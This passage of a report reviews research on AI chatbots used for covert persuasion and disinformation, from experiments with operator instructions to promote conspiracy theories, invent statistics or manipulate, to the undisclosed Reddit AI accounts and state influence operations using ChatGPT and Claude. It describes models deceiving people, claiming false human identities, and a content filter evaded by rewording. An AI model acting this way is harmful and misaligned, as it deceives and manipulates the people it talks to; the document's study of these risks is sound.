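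Participants also liked the chatbot better when it promoted the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more that was new to them (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They did not rate it as more biased. They had all picked theories they half believed, so the chatbot that argued for the theory was partly agreeing with them, and people like being agreed with. Their trust in AI rose slightly after both kinds of conversation, and more after the misleading kind. An operator could apparently mislead people without making them like the chatbot less.

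OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. Told to promote a theory, it complied in 21.4% of conversations, refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Participants it was meant to persuade believed their theory 14 points less afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time, although the consumer version of an earlier Claude model had refused every request for health falsehoods in the audit by Modi and colleagues. The two studies covered different subjects and used different set-ups, since Costello and colleagues wrote the model's standing instructions themselves, as an operator would.

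### Correcting the false belief

The false beliefs were easy to correct straight away. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice saying that the chatbot might have used false information. Next, they talked to a second chatbot, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level.

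The last experiment makes it less likely that the notice simply taught people to distrust chatbots. People in that experiment who had heard the case against their theory received the same kind of follow-up conversation, and their belief stayed low.

Few victims of a real campaign would receive such a correction. Most would never learn that they had been misled, and nobody else would have a transcript of what the chatbot had told them. The correction also came within minutes, before participants could repeat the theory to friends or form other beliefs based on it. The drop of 19.2 points is therefore closer to a best case than to what a newspaper's fact-check would achieve.

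### False conclusions from true facts

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a theory then moved people by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against one remained about as effective as before. The researchers had not registered this experiment in advance and call its results exploratory.

Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in the model's effect largely to its failure to follow instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations it did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while listing the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But the model's arguments were also weaker when it did argue for the theory, raising belief by about 8 points, or 64% of the standard model's effect. On these figures, the weaker arguments account for slightly more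 than half of the drop.

The remaining 8 points are worrying because the model achieved them with claims that were mostly true. Misleading people with true statements is called "paltering". A chatbot can do this by picking suspicious facts, leaving out their context, or placing two facts side by side so that the reader infers a connection. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. A fact-checker who examined those conversations one claim at a time would find relatively little to flag.

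### Who moved, and what they would share

Some participants were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated how far apart a person's belief would be after hearing the case for a theory and after hearing the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. More educated people were slightly more resistant.

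Age, race, religiosity and political identification, several of which researchers put into personas, were not reliably associated with how much people's views shifted. An operator who chose targets by age or party would therefore have gained little here. The analysis does not show whether different arguments would suit different age groups, because the researchers did not tell the models to tailor their arguments to age.

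For a rumour to spread, people have to pass it on as well as believe it. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Among participants given the case against their theory, the share who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2.

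Arguing for a theory had much less effect. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 percentage points after a conversation with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The share fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory.

This result does not rule out an effect. Each combination of model and side had only about 160 participants, so a real rise of 8 or 9 percentage points could easily fail a significance test. The misleading conversations probably made people somewhat more willing to share the theory. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on people's posts as arguing for it.

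Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a campaign that relies on its targets to spread a story would be less likely to succeed than one meant only to keep them at home on election day. But the participants never published anything, and they knew that researchers would read what they wrote.

All four experiments used people who were undecided about a theory they had chosen themselves. This makes the comparison between the two sides fair, but it also makes the falsehood easier to promote than it would be in most campaigns. People who have never thought about a theory might be harder to interest, and those who firmly reject it might be harder to persuade.

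### Adding invented statistics and personal data

Participants in the conspiracy experiments described their own doubts to the chatbot, but the models had no profile of them. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tried to separate the effects of a profile and invented evidence. Each of the 33 participants completed six rounds on different topics, such as whether to limit space tourism. In four rounds, they defended their own opinion against GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. In the other two, they read a short argument written by a person or by the model.

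The plain debater was given no special tactics. A second version could invent statistics and sources when real ones did not exist. A third was given the participant's age, gender, profession, education, country and scores on a short personality test. The mixed version used three copies of the model, which exchanged messages hidden from the participant before each reply. One copy suggested how to approach that person, the next supplied statistics to match, and the last wrote the reply. The table shows the average shift towards the model's side on a 7-point scale and the share of participants who moved that way, with 95% margins of error.

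| Round | Average shift | Share who moved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 42.7 ± 17.1 |
| Debate with invented statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 43.5 ± 16.9 |
| Debate with personal data | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34.0 ± 16.9 |
| Mixed debate | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51.0 ± 17.0 |
| Argument written by a person | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32.1 ± 16.3 |
| Argument written by the model | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 45.9 ± 17.1 |

Invented statistics alone barely made the model more persuasive, and personal data alone seems, if anything, to have made it less so. The model spent much of its reply sympathising with the participant and restating their opinion, which left less room for evidence. The invented statistics were often badly chosen. In one debate, a participant wanted companies to disclose their effect on the climate, and the model objected with figures on how much disclosure would cost them.

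Only the mixed version, which combined personal data with false statistics, did better than the plain debate, by 0.36 points on the 7-point scale. Timm and colleagues argue that a false statistic persuades when it addresses something the person cares about. This is plausible, but the mixed version also included a private discussion, which might have improved the replies even without personal data or false statistics. A fair test would give the plain debater the same chance to plan.

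The margins of error are also so wide that any of these differences could be due to chance. The paper's abstract compares 51% for the mixed debate with 32% for an argument written by a person, but the two differ in writer, format and tactics. The gap between the mixed and the plain debate is 8 percentage points. The topics were matters of opinion, so the experiment tested the effect of false evidence but not whether people can be persuaded of false conclusions.

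The price is easier to establish. A mixed debate cost about 0.45 cents, so $100 would pay for some 22,000 of them.

Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in the Era of “Alternative Facts”*, had GPT-4 write headlines promoting well-known conspiracy theories, such as a flat Earth or a link between vaccines and autism, and tailor each one to a demographic group. OpenAI's filter blocked the phrase "white genocide", but not requests for the same idea in other words. Paid online workers then judged the headlines along with real news and false headlines written by people.

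The workers correctly labelled 82.3% of the real news, 32.3% of the falsehoods written by people and 35.8% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4's headlines were therefore no more deceptive overall than the human-written ones, but workers who shared the intended reader's traits found them harder to identify as false.

Gabriel and colleagues report only the p-value of this correlation, about 0.00000009. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean the effect was large. With 10,000 ratings, a correlation of about 0.05 would produce the same p-value. The experiment also had no untailored headlines by GPT-4, so it compares readers who match a headline with readers who don't. The earlier experiments on tailoring showed that a matched message can work better than a mismatched one and still be no better than a good generic message. People in the targeted groups may also have already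 been more inclined to believe these theories.

Tailoring may help true messages just as much. In a later paper, *MisinfoEval* (2024), the same researchers had GPT-4 explain why a headline was true or false. People whose explanation matched at least two of their five traits judged 85.9% of headlines correctly, compared with 76.7% in the comparison group. The paper describes that group's explanations as untailored in one place and mismatched in another, so it is unclear which comparison the 9-point gap represents. Neither paper tests whether a tailored correction can undo a tailored falsehood.

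### Manipulative tactics and behaviour

Akbulut and colleagues varied the chatbot's tactics instead of the truth of its conclusion. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment. They then instructed it either to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform, or to pursue the goal without inventing information or deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and 8.8% under the others.

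The extra manipulation made little difference. On public policy, the effects of the two sets of instructions were statistically indistinguishable. On finance, the manipulative instructions were better at strengthening people's existing preferences but not at reversing them. They reversed more preferences only on health.

Some tactics may have backfired. In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it had made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is.

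Participants also made choices they believed had real consequences. On policy, those who talked to the model were more likely to sign a petition than those who read slanted information cards, but not detectably more likely to donate part of a bonus of about $3. On finance, they were more likely to stake a bonus of about $1 on the investment. On health, the model had no detectable effect on either task, but the cards for that subject were unusually persuasive and therefore harder for the model to outperform. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so the averages may not apply elsewhere.

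In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and Liu (2025) found larger effects among 233 people who chose between options in made-up situations. In financial decisions, about 60% of those who talked to either of two manipulative chatbots shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to a neutral one. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Bad choices had no real consequences in these situations, so people may have followed the chatbot more readily than they would in real life.

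### What ethics rules leave untested

No ethics board should approve the most informative experiment, which would leave people with a false belief and check months later whether they still held it and what they had done because of it. Researchers have designed their experiments to avoid this. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims before participants left. Timm and colleagues told participants straight after the debates that the facts were probably false, and they acknowledge that they therefore could not test whether the effects lasted. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, food supplements and charities in their experiments because they considered causing real harm indefensible.

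Researchers can follow people for months after correcting a false belief, because leaving them with an accurate one does no harm. They therefore know much more about how long the benefits of an accurate chatbot last than about how long the damage from a misleading one lasts.

The closest available evidence comes from persuasion on ordinary political issues. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of that effect had faded after a month. A false belief could fade faster because people keep encountering evidence against it. For example, anyone who visits the library in Nether Wick will see that the chairs are still there. A false belief could also last longer if the person joins a group that keeps repeating it, or if, like most conspiracy theories, it concerns something people cannot check in person.

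Ethics rules also affect who takes part. Sabour and colleagues screened out people at risk of harm, but a real operator might look for those people first.

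## Field experiments on persuasion in ordinary use

People mostly use chatbots for tasks such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet, and they encounter political arguments, if at all, while doing something else. Two large field experiments have tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use, one on a chatbot platform and one on a forum. Other researchers have estimated the cost of starting a political conversation with a stranger and studied how people feel about a campaign that uses a machine to do it.

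### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other common features of commercial chatbots. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. Of the 4,423 people who enrolled, 3,160 entered the main experiment after about four weeks of getting used to the chatbot. They also asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual model, so that the new chatbot would feel familiar.

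For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people used a version with a confidential instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against each person's existing view of UBI. It could raise UBI only when a conversation touched on a related subject such as jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of them to a final survey that included a single conversation with a second chatbot, which openly challenged their view of UBI, and 514 of them answered that survey.

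The researchers picked UBI to give the hidden instruction a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits naturally into everyday conversations about work and money.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval (SD) | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a 5-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
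| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

One open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The interval for the hidden effect just includes zero. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant because they had preregistered a one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the intended direction (p = 0.025). The weekly single-question surveys detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up. The hidden instruction probably had some effect, but the evidence for even a small one is weak.

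### Why the hidden effect was small

Many people never received the message. Velez and colleagues expected the chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone, but after five weeks it had done so for only a third of the group. For all participants, they then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on its home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching this share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

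If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on those who saw a mention was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues estimate a slightly larger effect, 0.068 SD, because they count only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of hearing such an argument by 51 percentage points, and some of the other mentions took no clear side. By either estimate, people who received the message moved less than a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap.

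The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open version. Arguments against UBI often began by conceding its benefits. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and the platform deleted forced-sounding closing paragraphs before the user saw them.

Timing probably mattered too. People who had the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while those in the other group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had given the chatbot an opening to raise UBI. Among them, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These recent users were not a random sample and may differ from the others, but the figure suggests that much of the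 effect had faded by the time most participants answered.

More mentions did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group's views shifted no more than the second's. Even 1.87 brief mentions in eight weeks is very few, so this result is a poor guide to the effect of daily repetition.

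A hidden instruction can evidently persuade people once they are talking about the subject it concerns, so secrecy alone does not explain the main experiment's weak result. Before that experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot. Half got a version with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and half got a balanced version. The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the effect was no longer detectable.

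In that test, participants' agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD at first and was still down by about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. This result is particularly relevant to disinformation because the belief concerns a matter of fact, and the change lasted better than the overall shift in attitudes. However, the researchers had not registered the test in advance, and this was one of five questions.

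Users of the UBI chatbot rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the other users trusted theirs and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company deploying such a chatbot would risk losing customers. The risk looks fairly small on these figures, but participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which may have kept dissatisfied users on the platform.

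### What a different operator might achieve

The experiment tested one issue that few people care much about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in a prominent election, where people have firmer views. Opportunities for persuasion would also be rarer. Only 0.7% of the conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, even though the experiment ended about five weeks before election day. They also cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a popular chatbot would still receive 100,000 such requests in every billion conversations.

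An operator could also push harder than this experiment did. Its chatbot made its case at most once per conversation and had no training to make it more persuasive. Pushing harder would have a drawback, since people who had the open conversation already rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than those who had a neutral chat.

The chatbot was told to argue about a policy but was not told to invent anything. This limits what the result shows about disinformation, because some falsehoods can be very short. Changing someone's mind about UBI in 54 words is hard, but telling a resident of Nether Wick that the polling station has moved takes about ten, and the resident may have no prior opinion to overcome. None of the field experiments described here tested such a lie, and one that did would be hard to justify.

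The experiment also had no network of accounts that appeared to agree with one another, the mechanism that most worries Schroeder and colleagues. It cannot show how long either effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small.

Two features of the sample could also matter. Participants had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. About half were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states.

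### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Participants in the other field experiment did not consent to it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, without disclosing that language models wrote the comments. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

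The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply:

- A generic reply, for which the models saw only the post.
- A personalised reply, for which another model had read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
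- A reply in the forum's own style, from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

For every post, the system drafted 16 replies and a model chose among them in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, on average about 15 minutes later.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and the ones in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments. Taken at face value, the personalised replies' rate would place them in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular users.

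The comparison with human users is weak, however. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to a person or a model. They compared the best of 16 drafts with whatever ordinary users wrote, presumably including many hasty comments. They also discarded posts whose authors later deleted them, which left 478 of 1,061. If unpersuaded authors were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would exaggerate the models' success. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the personalised rate to about 8%, assuming deletions were equally common in all three groups. The Decoder gives raw totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which is also about 8%.

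It is also unclear what a delta measures. It shows that someone publicly credited an argument on a forum where this is expected. The researchers did not ask anyone later whether they still held the new view. People who invite counterarguments are also probably easier to persuade than others.

The comparison between personalised and generic replies is sounder because the researchers randomised it. The difference was 1.2 percentage points, and with roughly 160 posts in each group, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. The result is consistent with the small benefit of personal data found in larger studies, but the experiment was too small to detect a benefit of that size. Training a model on successful comments seems to have backfired, since its replies did only about half as well as the generic ones.

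### Invented people with real arguments

After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts, using the language model Llama 3.3 to label the tactics in each.

In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a traumatic experience. In 46%, it referred to the identity of the other person or of a group. Almost two-thirds appealed to personal experience, which a language model does not have. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. Most comments (93%) disagreed with or corrected the author, though 73% also conceded something.

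With these tactics, a comment can make a good argument about teachers' pay and still deceive the reader about who is making it. Under Zaller's model, a false identity should lower the reader's resistance, but it is not known whether it did so here. The released comments do not show which of the three groups each belonged to, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether false identities earned more deltas.

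The researchers' labels are probably good enough for a rough picture. Two people checked 400 of the labels for cognitive biases and agreed closely with the model, but the researchers checked the identity labels in only 100 cases. They also conclude that the accounts cited outside authorities and disagreed much more than human users do. That comparison relies on earlier studies of the forum, because the researchers did not analyse human comments from the same threads.

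According to the abstract, no user ever said they suspected that an AI had written the comments. Some may have wondered without saying so, but 34 accounts evidently operated for four months without being exposed. This may be the experiment's most useful finding for an influence operation, and it does not depend on the disputed persuasion rates.

### The breach of consent

The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers asked neither the moderators nor the users for permission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important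 enough to justify it. They said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study, according to the abstract. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had also advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The advice was not legally binding.

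The moderators filed a complaint, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. The short abstract is therefore the main account of their results.

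Researchers could probably have done the study with permission. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed that someone might try to persuade them but did not know the topic. Their approach is somewhat less realistic, but the Reddit experiment lacked a sound human comparison, was not published in full, and deceived people who had come to the forum to argue in good faith.

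### What a conversation costs

The Reddit accounts had a free audience because users there had asked for arguments. Elsewhere, an operator usually has to buy attention. Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated what this would cost per persuaded voter by using three methods to recruit people to talk to a chatbot.

The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that offered no payment, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering participants $1 reduced the total cost per conversation to $2.64, and on the survey site Prolific it was $2.39. The researchers assumed that each conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect remaining after five weeks in their experiment on college fees for illegal immigrants. At that rate, winning one supporter takes 20 conversations, which would cost about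 $48 on Prolific.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues used YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, which cost about 5 cents per viewing in the 2024 election. A campaign video had been about as persuasive as the chatbot in the experiment, but people watch advertisements less carefully at home. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain in that setting. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%.

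| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, 1% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, 14% of effect survives | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

The last row applies the experts' median answer to Chen and colleagues' figures, and it reverses the result. Their headline comparison of $48 to $74 for chatbots with $100 for conventional campaigning holds only if advertisements lose nearly all of their effect outside the laboratory and chatbots lose none. The cheapest chatbot beats the advertisements only when less than about 2% of the advertisements' effect survives. The published version of the paper gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, according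 to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Some difference between the two is reasonable, because someone typing replies pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But a chatbot would surely lose some of its effect too. Chen and colleagues noticed that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from Meta. The $53 figure also includes people who typed only one message, and excluding them raises it to about $73.

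Running the model accounted for only 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would save an operator little more than 1%, whereas one that was twice as persuasive would halve the cost per voter. The approach is also limited in scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, and they suspect that the estimate is too high because people respond better to a university than to most other advertisers.

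### How people judge a campaign that uses AI

A campaign that openly uses a chatbot may also annoy the people it contacts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. The table shows how each feature changed the average answer on a 7-point scale, with the American figure first.

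| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Perceived positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

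People disliked both the use of AI and attempts at persuasion. Every difference was statistically significant except on willingness to take part, where the differences for AI and the American difference for persuasion were not. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that AI would make an attempt at persuasion especially objectionable. They found no such effect in the United States, and in Britain people disliked the combination somewhat less than their separate reactions to AI and persuasion would suggest. People who considered AI risky reacted more strongly against it.

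Using AI did not make people less willing to take part, which is slightly surprising given how much they objected to it. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot, perhaps because it spares them an argument with a person. The American result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. If the pattern is real, chatbots might reach some voters whom canvassers cannot.

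Stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour, though. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale in both countries, but fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement went on to write two messages. The survey participants read a short description instead of talking to a chatbot, so their irritation may also differ from what they would feel in a real conversation.

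These penalties should deter a party that cares about its reputation more than they deter a covert operation. Participants learned from the descriptions that the campaign used AI or wanted to persuade them, but a disinformation campaign would conceal both. It would also have no public name for people to resent. An operator could even run an irritating chatbot in an opponent's name to turn people against that opponent, although neither this survey nor the field experiments tested that.

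## What has been observed in real influence operations

Covert operators do not publish their results, so outsiders have to infer what they do from partial evidence. An AI developer can read what an operator typed into the developer's model, sometimes before the first post appears. Anthropic, quoted by the Orlando radio station WDBO, said that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". A social media company can see accounts, followers and shares but often cannot tell what wrote a post. Leaked documents show what an organisation planned or hoped to sell. Evidence of whether anybody changed their mind is not routinely available from any of these sources.

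Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company considers its most notable and novel, not its most typical, so counting them doesn't show how common misuse is. What a developer publishes may also be affected by the credit it gains for catching an operation and the embarrassment of missing one that succeeded. An operator who downloads an open-weight model, which is available to anyone, and runs it on a private machine leaves no record with any developer. Some operators use several models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so each developer may see only part of an operation.

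View counts can also overstate an operation's reach. Gordon (2026) reports in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* that Matryoshka, a Russian operation that published fake videos before the 2026 American midterms, appears to have inflated its own view counts.

### What operators asked the models to do

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel. Its website ranked countries on an index of "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

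The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the website on five platforms, replies to real Substack users, and German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. They also told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The website's text, which did not come from ChatGPT, shows why they wanted this help. It called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

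Most of the posts got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but for most of them OpenAI mentions only that an operator used ChatGPT to make logos and summarise activity, so the follower counts are weak evidence that the model's writing attracted anyone. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. Category One operations stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their own activity, while Category Three operations appear on several platforms and show some sign of reaching a real audience.

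OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations that did worse. The first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The second group called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. It ordered short comments in bulk, in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no engagement, and it rated the activity Category One.

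The data-centre posts often linked to genuine news stories, so the deception was largely about who was posting. OpenAI is not neutral here. It depends on data centres, which gives it an interest in linking criticism of them to Beijing, and some accounts connected to the second group falsely claimed that it had exposed its users' data. But its account is more credible because it also calls the debate legitimate and says it found no meaningful spread.

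Some operators targeted individuals. The first Chinese group asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to write personal attacks. ChatGPT also refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which led OpenAI to conclude that Chinese law enforcement was making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. The Breakout Scale is a poor measure of this kind of harm because the harm needs no audience beyond the target.

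Commercial operators sell similar services. In 2025 Anthropic described a business that used Claude to run fake political accounts for its clients. Candid.Technology, a technology news site, reports that the operation kept records of each account's character, past interactions and favoured themes. The accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. Anthropic linked the network to at least four campaigns and found them consistent with state-sponsored work, but could not tie them to a government. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though no post went viral.

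Anthropic's 2026 report adds nine influence cases, with origins in Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. In some, operators created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people and used them to promote the same political view over about a week, WDBO reports. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) recounts that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in volume. Iran also tried to use Claude to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents (Bezhan, *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*).

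In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that contain the clearest plans for tailoring messages to individuals. The documents describe a system that collects people's posts, builds profiles of them and generates messages to suit each person. GoLaxy had gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The company denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. Even if the documents are accurate, the data collection does not show that tailored messages reached these people or influenced them. Cambridge Analytica exaggerated its abilities in its marketing, which is a reason to be cautious about GoLaxy's documents too.

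Apart from these plans, the tailoring in all these cases was fairly crude. Operators chose a language, a local grievance and an invented author, such as an immigrant mother or a clerk. These choices mostly defined the supposed writer or targeted a whole nation of readers. Operators came closest to individual tailoring when they replied to particular users or harassed people. They may be slow to adopt better methods, but they may also have little reason to, because personal data added little in experiments.

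### One propaganda site before and after a model

Threat reports rarely show what an operation could do without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares one operation before and after it adopted AI. The comparison was possible because DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, changed its methods almost overnight. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles from a few sources, mainly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little except the name of the publication. From that date, it used an OpenAI model, identified in one article as GPT-3, to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

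The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes to them. One note described an article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump and portraying Democrats and Joe Biden negatively. Others explained why a story had scored 75 for importance, so the operators apparently used the model to choose stories as well as to rewrite them. The site tailored its stories to one broad political audience and did not offer different versions to different readers.

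Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output was 2.4 times as high after the site switched to a language model. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the slowdown as the baseline to avoid overstating the increase. They acknowledge that something else, such as the number of staff, may have changed at the same time.

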